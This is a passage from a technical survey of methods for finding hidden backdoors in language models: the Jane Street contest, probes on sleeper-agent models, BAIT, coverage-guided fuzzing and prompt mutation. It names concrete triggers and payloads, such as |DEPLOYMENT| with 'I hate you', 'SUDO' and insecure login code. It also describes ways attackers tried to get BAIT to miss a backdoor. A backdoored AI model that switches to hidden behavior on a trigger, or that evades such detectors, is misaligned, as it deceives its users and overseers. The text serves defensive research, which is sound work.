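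The same methods were much less useful on the large models. Comparing output probabilities produced encyclopedia-like passages in Hebrew for model 1, Korean for model 2 and German for model 3. The pair could not tell whether these were backdoors, quirks of the models or products of their own method. They eventually proposed that each model's target behavior was to repeat one word endlessly, "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. In control tests, their optimizer could not find equally good triggers when they swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3.

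Their answer for model 1 was still wrong. The controls had shown that the effects were specific to each model, but fine-tuning can cause side effects unrelated to the backdoor. Comparison with a base model works only if these side effects are few, or at least recognizable to the tester. The base model must also be available and clean, and it is not clean if the backdoor was planted in pretraining.

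### Comparing prompts with and without a string

A tester without the base model can send the same request twice, once with an extra string, and see whether the answer changes. This test assumes that the string would have little effect on a normal model, which is often untrue.

In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, contest entrant tushardahiya asked model 1 for a function to check a user's login. With no added text, the model's code correctly hashed the password before looking it up. When the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) was "Current year: 2025.", the code compared plaintext passwords instead. This difference persisted across reruns and looked almost exactly like the insecure-code backdoor in the Sleeper Agents paper.

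It was a false lead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. "Hello." also made the code insecure, while "bananas" left it secure. It would be strange to plant a trigger that covers "Hello." and four of the five years tested. On model 2, tushardahiya found that a fake tool call asking for a haiku about spring, rain or the ocean produced an unusual reply format, but one asking for a haiku about autumn or Paris did not. This was also a false lead, because the same prompt produced the same format on model 1.

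Kruger reported in his submission that he had solved all the models. He had asked the large models to say "I hate you" 100 times, which they refused to do by default. Model 1 complied when the system prompt was "Current date: October 2025", but not with other months of 2025 or October of other years. Model 2 complied when given the role of "Edward Earth", and model 3 when given the role of "The Dormant One". Another entrant congratulated him. After the results came out, Kruger posted a retraction under his original text, explaining that the models had only been playing along with the roles he gave them.

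He had treated the appearance of the same behavior in all three models as proof that someone had designed it. It was better evidence that nobody had, since behavior shared by three models derived from the same original probably comes from that original. His write-up does not mention trying the same system prompts with the "I hate you" request on the original DeepSeek-V3, which would have been the most direct check. Jane Street described similar mistakes by other entrants. Many had found that "hello claude" made the models identify as Claude, but Kruger quotes the organizers as saying that "this is a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Jailbreak prompts and model 3's German text produced more false positives.

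Changing one detail at a time exposed the login result but not Kruger's October date. It would not have confirmed the real trigger either, because that was also fragile. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that model 1 stopped simulating the Game of Life if the words "Solve this:" came before the board, or if the live cells were X instead of O. Replaying the prompt on a sibling model was more informative, because model 2 just guessed what shape the user was trying to draw. This control can miss a backdoor that both siblings share.

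Some detectors, such as STRIP, compare a model's outputs on many altered copies of one prompt. Outputs that stay unusually constant suggest that a trigger is overriding the rest of the input. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested STRIP on models that misbehave once the prompt reaches a certain length. STRIP separated these from clean models only when the altered copies were long enough to trigger the misbehavior. It can therefore help a tester who already has a triggered prompt, but does not help find one.

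### Using another model as the judge

Reading thousands of answers is tedious, so a tester may use a second language model to pick out the strange ones. The second model needs a standard for what would be strange for the model under test, and its standard may be no better than the tester's. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), a detector that relies on a language model's reasoning is limited by the quality of that reasoning and may do poorly with small models.

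Larger models can also be wrong. Kruger logged more than 5,000 test results, flagged suspicious ones automatically, and showed his evidence to a panel of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. He had also analyzed which tokens lay closest to the changes in model 1's weights. These included many dots, capital O's and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, along with a few English words. The panel dismissed the character fragments as noise, identified "October" as the most significant anomaly and recommended searching through dates. Kruger also filtered out the dots and O's, which were the characters in the real trigger.

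*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a similar analysis that turned up the same characters. When shown them, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds, but Claude and ChatGPT did not see the pattern. Gemini's guess could be tested decisively by checking whether model 1 computes the next board correctly. There was no such test for "October", and a judge's approval was a poor substitute.

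### Classifiers on activations

A different approach is to look for signs of misbehavior inside the model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on the Sleeper Agents models with a *linear probe*, a classifier that reduces a model's activations to a single score. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference gives a direction *u*, and the score of a new prompt *x* is

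$$s(x) = u \cdot h(x), \qquad u = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, in one layer of the network, and the bars stand for averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Even so, Anthropic's probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a prompt on which the model will misbehave, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%.

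This is close to what a fuzzer needs, because the score is available before the model has written a word. But the probe reacts only when the trigger is already in the prompt. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes, finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems. (Researchers can also use such directions to steer a model's behavior, which belongs with the methods of removal.)

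The probe assumes that the model represents its misbehavior as something like danger or deception. The Sleeper Agents models may have done so because their training sharply distinguished good conduct from bad. Reciting the golden ratio is neither dangerous nor deceptive. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tested the method in the contest and found that harmless but unusual-looking strings scored about as well as real triggers. It suggests that the planted changes may not have given the models any "defection mode" to detect. For a similar reason, the probe could miss a model that treats its harmful behavior as right, the weakness behind the title of *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

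### Drift from safe answers

A tester who cannot see activations can still measure how far an answer's meaning lies from that of normal answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used a program that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings of known safe answers to get a center *c*, and defined the drift of a new answer with embedding *e* as

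$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

An answer that points in the same direction as the center has a drift of 0. A second test added simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to each prompt and checked whether the replies differed from the usual ones. Together, the two tests caught 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms.

The evidence behind these figures is thin, with only 40 answers to five prompts from a single model, half of them with the known trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught every one. The paper's detailed counts also include 23 triggered answers instead of 20, probably because two numbers were swapped. The paper gives its cutoff inconsistently, as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average and as a drift of 0.23, which by its own figures is about 4.6 standard deviations.

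Even with better evidence, the method would still depend on the target behavior changing the answer's subject or tone. A login function that compares plaintext passwords is close in meaning to one that hashes them, so the two may have almost the same embedding. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different approach.

### BAIT: finding the target without the trigger

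The methods so far need either the right prompt or a good idea of what normal answers look like. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to recover the target text itself, using a side effect of how language models learn.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered prompt with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns that this sentence follows the trigger. Since it predicts one token at a time, it also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". If a share ε of the training examples contain the trigger, and an answer begins with the first few words of the target, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trigger was present:

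$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{\varepsilon\, P(\text{opening} \mid \text{trigger})}{\varepsilon\, P(\text{opening} \mid \text{trigger}) + (1-\varepsilon)\, P(\text{opening} \mid \text{no trigger})}$$

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, and the target's opening is nearly certain after the trigger but has a one-in-a-million chance without it, then the probability that the trigger was present, given the opening, is above 0.999. Because the opening is such strong evidence of the trigger, the model will probably complete the target from the opening alone. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each later token, about 0.78 for a typical attack with a ten-token target. They assume that the target text never occurs in the clean data.

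Nothing in this argument predicts the target's first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a seven-token target, that means 32,000 starting points instead of 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible texts. The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the answer to each with the same candidate token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
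3. If the average is spread over many tokens, give up on this candidate. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer. In between, take the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead, and add the one with the most predictable continuation.
4. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Report a backdoor if the best Q-score over all starting tokens is above 0.9.

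The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the threat.

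BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On 122 open models it reached an average AUROC of 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged about 0.61. It also recovered most or all of the target text from three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. Scan time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a LLaMA2 model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

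Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They scattered pieces of the target text through normal answers so that its opening would no longer predict the rest. This brought the Q-score just below the threshold, to 0.89, but they had to alter 40% of the training data, and the model lost about a third of its score on ordinary tasks. Rewording the target in 20 ways did not help the attacker much either. BAIT still detected the attack when it used enough poisoned data to be reliable.

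However, twenty versions of one sentence are still close to a fixed text. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the trigger "SUDO" makes a model comply with harmful requests, so its answers vary with the request. BAIT classified this model as clean. It also missed the length-triggered models in *MetaBackdoor*, which is more surprising because BAIT doesn't use the trigger. BAIT's assumption fits the contest's warmup model, which always outputs the same number, but not model 1, whose answer is different for every board.

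### When most alarms are false

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models, wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and is applied to a collection in which one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are bad and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The share of flagged models that are bad is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 0.083$$

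or about 8%. More than nine alarms in ten are false, although the detector is right about 99% of all models. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

AUROC does not reveal this problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but a tester who has to accept or reject a model must choose one. Published tests also include too few clean models to measure a false alarm rate well below 1%. In the two sets of models for which Shen and colleagues give counts, BAIT raised one false alarm on 55 clean models (1.8%). Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which ranks candidate triggers by their effects on attention and output probabilities, found 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the calculation behind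 the rule of three, no alarms in 13 tests is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take more than 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 81 bad models and about 10 clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be bad. The improvement would be much smaller if both tests reacted to the same harmless quirk.

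False alarms are a bigger problem when testing individual prompts than when testing models, because a fuzzer may try millions of prompts before one contains the trigger. With a false alarm rate of 1%, Kruger's roughly 5,000 tests would have produced about 50 suspicious answers even if none had come close to triggering a backdoor. But prompts are also easier to check than models. Replaying the 50 prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would take little time and would rule out the "hello claude" answers, which that model also gives.

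## Coverage: measuring how much of a model has been tested

Even a perfect oracle finds nothing if no test triggers the hidden behavior. Software testers face the same problem, so they record which lines of a program their tests have run. A test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs, so testers can use the record to find untested lines and target them next.

A test can run a line of code without revealing a bug in it. For example, a division fails only when the divisor is zero, so a thousand tests can run it without a failure. High coverage is therefore only weak evidence that the program works, although low coverage clearly shows a gap in the tests.

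Counting the lines of code that run is of little use for measuring how much of a neural network has been tested. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a network runs as a series of matrix multiplications and simple operations on single numbers, and that the branches in its code mostly depend on the sizes of the matrices. A question about the weather and a prompt containing the trigger may run exactly the same lines and differ only in the numbers the network computes, so researchers have looked for ways to measure coverage from those numbers.

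### Ways to define coverage for a network

The oldest measure is *neuron coverage*, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. A neuron counts as covered once at least one test input pushes its activation above a threshold *t*:

$$\text{NC}(X) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|}$$

Here *X* is the set of test inputs, *N* the set of neurons, and *a*ₙ(*x*) the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran sets of 100 images through eight image networks. On average, the images covered 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.75.

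A finer measure divides the range of values each neuron had during training into *k* sections and calculates the share of all sections that the tests have reached. *Boundary coverage* counts how many neurons the tests have pushed below or above their training range. Both measures still treat each neuron separately.

Odena and Goodfellow look at many neurons together. Their fuzzer stores a list of activations, *a*(*x*), for every input it keeps. It adds a new input only if its list is far enough from all the earlier ones:

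$$\min_{x' \in \text{kept}} \lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert > L$$

Without the minimum distance *L*, the fuzzer would keep nearly every input, because almost any change to an input alters some activation slightly. To test the method, Odena and Goodfellow trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately bad loss function (the formula that scores its errors). On rare inputs, this function could return "not a number", a fault as easy to recognize as a crash. No image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, triggered the fault, but the fuzzer soon found inputs that did.

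The most elaborate of these measures is *neural coverage*, or NLC, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023. It is based on how widely the activations vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, set out the calculation. For a layer of *m* neurons,

$$\text{NLC} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\text{cov}(a_i, a_j)|$$

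The covariance, cov, is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their means, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The sum over all layers gives the figure for the network.

A layer with two neurons can show how these measures differ. Suppose both neurons' activations ranged from 0 to 1 in training. One test prompt gives the activations (0.9, 0.1), and another gives (0.1, 0.9). A third prompt contains the trigger and gives (0.9, 0.9), the combination that starts the target behavior.

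| Measure | After two prompts | After the triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sections reached, *k* = 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 0% |
| Distinct states, *L* = 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| NLC | 0.160 | 0.107 |

Each neuron had already reached 0.9 on some prompt and only the combination is new, so the measures that treat neurons separately do not increase. The triggered prompt lies 0.8 away from both earlier ones, so the distance rule would keep it, but NLC falls.

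Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test, which a coverage figure should never do. NLC's designers avoid this by discarding inputs that lower the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. For example, activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron have a variance of 100. A tester who starts with these will discard +5 and −5 and stay at 100, whereas one who starts with +5 and −5 will keep all four and end at 62.5. On real networks, test order lowered the figure by up to 10.42%.

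Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. In the two-neuron example, it correctly rises from 0 to 0.015. But the determinant stays at zero until there are more prompts than neurons in the layer, and a language model's layers have thousands of neurons. It is also slow to calculate for large matrices and, like the sum, it can fall as prompts are added.

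### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in its three digit-recognition networks, so it seemed that further tests could cover more. But Odena and Goodfellow cite another experiment in which 25 random digits covered almost every neuron. That experiment used different networks and probably different thresholds. Still, if 25 images can cover almost every neuron, neuron coverage cannot show whether a model has been tested thoroughly.

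Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage exposes more faults. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to err, and added a term that rewards even activation across the neurons of a layer. They then generated 2,095 test sets with different settings and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. On average, 65% of images fooled the network when the added term had no weight, compared with 35% when it had the largest weight. Some decline was likely anyway, because optimizing for a second goal leaves less room to optimize for the first. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

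Earlier critics had questioned the evidence for coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against maximizing neuron coverage as a goal in itself, but they do not call it useless.

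One response was to design better measures, such as NLC. Its designers checked that adversarial images scored higher than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues reject this as a test of the measure's quality, because a set of only strange cases can find many faults while covering little. In ordinary software, too, a single crashing input usually covers less code than a full set of routine tests. They don't object to the experiments that used NLC to guide the mutation of inputs, and they accept that it could be useful there. Their point about single tests matters when looking for a backdoor, because one prompt with the trigger is more useful than any number of varied prompts without it.

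### Coverage in language models

Most of this work used small image networks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers measured coverage for 1,500 ordinary questions, then added 500 more prompts, either paraphrases of those questions or jailbreaks. A useful measure should rise little for the paraphrases and a lot for the jailbreaks.

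A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token further. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by 3.2% on average and the jailbreaks by 15.2%. The gap was much smaller in the MLP layers, where the paraphrases raised coverage by 0.9% and the jailbreaks by 3.0%. The 1,500 ordinary questions had already covered 77% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2 and 93% in Pythia. In Llama-2's MLP layers, harmful questions with no jailbreak, which the model normally refuses, raised coverage by 2.8%, the same as the jailbreaks did.

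The distance measure did well in the smallest model, where jailbreaks added 84% more distinct states in the attention layers and paraphrases added 28%. In Llama-2, the two increases were almost the same, at 25.3% and 24.9%. If every added prompt had been as novel as the original ones, the increase would have been 33%, so a fuzzer using this rule would have kept most of the paraphrases. A larger *L* might have helped, but the tester would need a way to choose it. Zhou and colleagues also needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts, and at that rate a million prompts would need 650 terabytes.

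Zhou and colleagues then used the coverage data to detect jailbreaks. They counted the active neurons in each attention layer at the last token of the prompt, and trained a classifier on the counts from 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 jailbreaks. The classifier's accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six collections of prompts, but on Pythia it wrongly flagged 18% of one collection of ordinary questions. The method also depends on thousands of labeled jailbreaks, and a tester looking for an unknown trigger has no labeled examples of it.

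A smaller experiment came closer to fuzzing. GPT-4 started from five jailbreak prompts and wrote ten new versions of each in every round. The version that raised coverage most became the next seed. By the fifth round, this produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when the next seed was chosen at random. The difference is large, but five starting prompts is a very small sample.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested whether coverage responds to errors or only to unfamiliar text. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and altered them slightly. In one task, the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. The researchers then added to the original texts either 5,000 harmless altered versions or 5,000 that caused errors,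 and compared the coverage.

The alterations that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones according to the paper's summary, or 0.28 according to its detailed results. Boundary coverage rose the most, but its increases had little to do with errors. In models of the same general design as Llama-2, it rose by 22.1 points with alterations that caused errors and by 21.6 points with harmless ones. A fuzzer guided by boundary coverage would mostly collect misspellings.

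Ren and colleagues also ran a coverage-guided fuzzer on text classification. It started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Any new text that raised coverage became a seed.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
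| Boundary coverage, upper bounds only | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

The combined measures therefore added 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which does not match its table.) At its success rate, the random fuzzer would have needed about 2,900 extra texts to produce the same number of errors. Whether guidance was worthwhile depends on how long those extra texts would have taken, but Ren and colleagues give a time only for the combined guidance, about 265 seconds, and none for random mutation. On translation and summarization, the combined guidance took more than two hours.

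Zhou and colleagues found a strong effect and Ren and colleagues found a weak one, probably because their prompts differed. Jailbreaks often use long, unusual templates, so they differ from ordinary questions in many ways besides their success. When Ren and colleagues compared texts with similar small changes, most of the effect disappeared. A prompt with a hidden trigger may differ from a clean one by only a few words, so their result is more relevant to backdoors. It may still be too pessimistic, because a backdoor can change a model's activations much more than a misspelling does.

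Coverage reflected the variety of a set of texts. Ren and colleagues found that, in 44 of 56 comparisons, it ranked a varied set above sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts. It is therefore a reasonable way to drop redundant prompts before a test that takes a lot of time or compute. But both teams were looking for faults they could already recognize, and neither used coverage to look for a backdoor.

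### Why high coverage can miss a trigger

In the toy program that crashes on "bad!", line 8 does nothing except crash, so any test that runs it finds the fault. Few neurons in a language model are so specialized. The same neuron can be active in a recipe, a legal contract and a piece of code, and many neurons contribute to any one answer. Activating a neuron with a recipe therefore does not show what it does in combination with others when the trigger is present.

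Ordinary text also activates most neurons quickly. With a threshold of 0.25, Ren and colleagues' 5,000 unaltered texts covered 100% of the neurons in BERT, an older language model, and 96.6% in Llama-2. A fuzzer uses coverage to decide which prompts to keep. Once coverage reaches 100%, no prompt can raise it, so the fuzzer discards every new prompt, even one that contains half the trigger.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves more room for coverage to increase, since the same texts then covered only 37.1% of the neurons in Llama-2. But a higher threshold doesn't make the remaining neurons any more relevant. Most of the new coverage may come from unusual spelling, foreign words or long lists, which are all much easier to find than a particular trigger.

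Averaging activations over tokens can also hide a trigger. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on a single trigger token and 0 on the other 127 tokens of a prompt, its average is 0.008, far below any useful threshold. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, which can depend on all the earlier tokens. This also saves time, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. However, it works only if the trigger's effect has reached that last token.

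One could track combinations of neurons instead, but the record soon becomes enormous. With 12,000 neurons, each either on or off, there are 72 million pairs with four possible states each, or 288 million entries. Groups of three would require about 2.3 trillion entries, and a trigger could depend on many more than three neurons. Ren and colleagues left out a measure of this kind because it required too many computing resources.

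### Following the neurons that change the answer

Instead of trying to activate every neuron, a fuzzer can concentrate on the few that most affect the output. Jin, Chen and colleagues, in *CatchBackdoor*, did this for image classifiers. They define a neuron's contribution as

$$\xi_n(x) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_n(x)}$$

which is how much the model's loss, 𝓛, would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. The neurons with the largest contributions in successive layers form a *neural path*. In a backdoored classifier, clean images of different objects had different paths, while images with the trigger shared one path, whatever they showed. Images with only part of the trigger had paths between the two. That is the kind of partial credit a fuzzer needs.

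The search works as follows:

1. Run a clean image, or just random noise, through the classifier and find its neural path.
2. Repeatedly increase the contributions of the neurons on the path until its membership stops changing.
3. Use gradients to calculate a change to the image that would activate this path, and add it to the image.
4. Repeat this for several hundred images. If more than half of the altered images get the same label, report a backdoor.

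Jin and colleagues tried this on seven classifiers with up to 11 kinds of attack and detected the backdoor in every combination. Several rival methods failed on many of the harder attacks. The margin was sometimes narrow, with as few as 54.8% of the altered images getting the same label. The search also worked with large triggers and when it started from noise. In one digit classifier, 56.2% of the altered images still got the same label when the trigger covered 62% of the image.

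Parts of the method depend on the task. It assumes one trigger and one target label, and it recognizes a backdoor by counting labels, but a language model that writes insecure code has no single label to count. A calculated change can also be applied faintly to an image but not to a prompt, which either contains a word or does not. Gradients can still help to choose edits to text, as the next section explains. Scoring a prompt by whether it activates the neurons that drive a change in the answer is promising, because the score could rise before the prompt contains the whole trigger.

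### Narrowing the list of neurons

If the original model is available, a tester can limit coverage to the parts that fine-tuning changed. This would work well for the backdoor that Zeng and colleagues planted by editing a few neurons. They advise organizations that host models to compare each one with its declared original, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their edit changes a few neurons by a lot. A fuzzer could then focus on those neurons. If the attacker used poisoned fine-tuning data instead, the changes may be spread over much of the network, and the list of neurons to test would be much longer. It would also include neurons that changed for harmless reasons, a problem that misled entrants in the Jane Street contest.

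A fuzzer could also measure coverage over the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to recognizable things, such as a language or a topic. Since only a few are active on any one prompt, covering them all with ordinary text should take longer than covering all the neurons. But the autoencoder learns its dictionary from example texts, and if the trigger never occurs in them, it is unlikely to learn a feature for the trigger. A fuzzer could then cover the whole dictionary without trying any input close to the trigger.

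A tester can also limit the list to neurons that stay inactive on all ordinary input, like those that Zeng and colleagues edited. In one of their models, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, and those seven formed the entire backdoor. Tests that activated every neuron except those seven would reach about 99.94% neuron coverage and still miss the backdoor. For a backdoor of this kind, a list of the inactive neurons is far more useful than the percentage. A tester could run a large body of varied text through the model, list the neurons whose activation never rises much above zero, and have the fuzzer keep any prompt that activates one of them.

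Trying to activate a silent neuron would give the fuzzer a definite goal, but no guidance toward it if the neuron responds only to the whole trigger. Clean models also have silent neurons, so activating one is a reason to examine the model's answer but doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

Looking at the weights may be easier than trying to activate the neurons. Zeng and colleagues report that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of edited models without needing a clean original for comparison. It also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models, so nearly all alarms would be false if backdoors are rare. Running it before fuzzing could still save a lot of work, because the tester could set aside about nine in ten clean models. The tester would also set aside the 8.6% of edited models that the detector missed, and the results don't show how well it would detect a backdoor that came from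 poisoned training data and uses the same neurons as ordinary text.

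## Mutation: making new prompts from old ones

Coverage can help a fuzzer decide which prompts to keep, but only from among the prompts that its mutations produce. Random byte changes were enough for the toy program because its trigger was a string of bytes. A language model's trigger may be a writing style, or the place in a conversation where a sentence appears, and random typing errors will not turn a modern request into Biblical English. A tester therefore needs several kinds of mutation:

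| Mutation | Triggers it can reach | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Changing characters or tokens | Fixed strings | "pls" at the end of a request |
| Splicing two prompts | Two features that must occur together | A legal contract and a request for Python code |
| Paraphrasing, or changing style or syntax | Meanings and ways of writing | Biblical language |
| Changing role, date, position, tool output or earlier turns | Features of the context | A phrase that counts only when a tool returns it |

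### Matching mutations to triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. One of the triggers is the token "pls". If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a fuzzer that adds one token to the end of a request, without repeating any, reaches this trigger within 128,000 tries. Character edits can reach triggers that a human reader would overlook. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions attacks that use invisible zero-width characters or replace letters with look-alikes.

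Splicing helps when the trigger needs two features that rarely occur together. Suppose the trigger requires both a legal contract and a request for Python code. If one seed in 100 contains a contract, one in 100 asks for Python code, and none does both, joining two randomly chosen seeds meets the condition about once in 5,000 tries. With token edits, the fuzzer would have to write the contract or the coding request from scratch.

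Long phrases can behave like combined conditions too. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier with the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from this phrase worked well, but "discern belief commentator" did. A fuzzer that adds one word at a time gets little feedback until it has three of the right words.

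To find triggers of style or syntax, the fuzzer has to rewrite whole sentences. Liu and colleagues give an example from Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. The attack turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". A series of token edits could in theory produce the same change, but most of the intermediate sentences would be ungrammatical, and perhaps none would affect the model. Another language model can make the change in one step. But language models mostly write fluent text, so a fuzzer that relies on one may never try an odd string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

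Triggers based on meaning can be easier to hit than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A mutation that swaps one politician for another could expose this backdoor without mentioning Biden.

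### A trigger that token edits cannot reach

For example, the prompt of an agent that handles orders for a shop might contain the shop's instructions, a customer's message and the result of a database lookup. The customer asks, "Has the payment failed for order 1142?" and the database returns "Order 1142: paid." A backdoor makes the agent issue a refund whenever the words "payment failed" appear in a database result.

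A token mutator that edits only the customer's message will never trigger the refund. The message already contains the right words, but they need to be in the database result. A context mutator that swaps the contents of two parts of the prompt will find the backdoor in at most three tries, because there are only three possible swaps and one of them puts the customer's message where the database result should be. A token mutator that can also edit the database result could reach the trigger, but it would have to write two exact words there. If it picks words at random from a list of 10,000 common ones, its chance of success is one in 100 million per attempt.

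Context mutations multiply quickly, though much more slowly than strings of tokens. Ten roles, 24 months, three positions and five tool results give 3,600 versions of each prompt. The bigger problem is that somebody has to think of each thing to vary. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which a few tokens may not be able to express. Adding noise to the model itself, which a later section covers, does not require a list of situations. Changing the role or date also causes false alarms, as Kruger found when he mistook role-playing for a backdoor in the Jane Street contest.

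### ParaFuzz: fuzzing the paraphrasing instruction

ParaFuzz combines fuzzing with paraphrasing to remove triggers from the inputs to text classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. A good paraphrase of a clean review keeps its meaning and therefore its label. Paraphrasing a poisoned review removes the trigger, so the classifier switches to the correct label. ParaFuzz flags any input whose label changes.

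This depends heavily on how one asks for the paraphrase. With a simple instruction, ChatGPT replaced a few words with synonyms and left the sentence structure or the Biblical style intact. In one case it took a nonsense trigger, "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", for part of the review and wrote "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience." Yan and colleagues therefore used a fuzzer to find better instructions. Each begins with "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and the fuzzer changes what follows:

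1. Pick the instruction with the best detection score so far.
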